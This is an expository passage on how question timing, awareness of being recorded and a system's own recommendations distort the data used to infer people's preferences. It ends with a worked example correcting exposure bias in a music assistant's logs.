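People who haven't yet acted on advice can say only how good it seems, so the timing of a question can change the answer. In a two-week study with eight people, Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected ratings of 71 chatbot conversations, first immediately and then about 44 hours later on average. Forty of the trust ratings changed, 32 of them downward. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that it had been repealed. The sample was very small, and trust was the only one of five measures to show a statistically significant change, so chance may have played a part.

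The form of the question also matters. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski recommended asking people for probabilities instead of a yes or no. Someone who says "yes, I'll exercise tomorrow" may be 55% sure or 95% sure, and an assistant needs the probability to decide whether to pay for a class.

### How watching and helping change the record

People who know that a system is watching may behave differently. One of Tempo's participants worked harder than usual, another tried to avoid distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp entirely. Their screenshots accurately recorded a week in which they had partly changed their behavior because of the recording. A few participants said that they became less aware of the system over time, and one forgot that it was running. Their later traces were probably more natural, but people who have forgotten about a recording won't think to pause it.

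Questions can have a similar effect. Answering repeated surveys made one participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study warier of a chatbot's praise. Other people can also alter the traces on purpose. Sapkota and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to change what a system infers about someone's goals, as earlier researchers had shown with spam email.

Systems that act on their guesses alter the later record. Milli and colleagues used tweets in date order as a baseline because the engagement ranking hadn't selected them. But people tend to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so over the years the ranking had influenced whom they followed, and therefore which tweets were in the baseline.

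Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally and finishes 70% of the tracks in each genre. A music assistant predicts that they prefer jazz, so it offers 90 jazz tracks and 10 folk tracks. The log then contains 63 completed jazz tracks and 7 folk tracks. An assistant that simply counted these would infer a 9-to-1 preference for jazz and offer even less folk the next week.

Dividing by the number of offers gives 70% for both, much as dividing by a survival rate corrects a count of bones. The assistant can do this only if it recorded what it offered. If the assistant stops offering folk altogether, its log will contain no evidence of whether the listener still likes folk.
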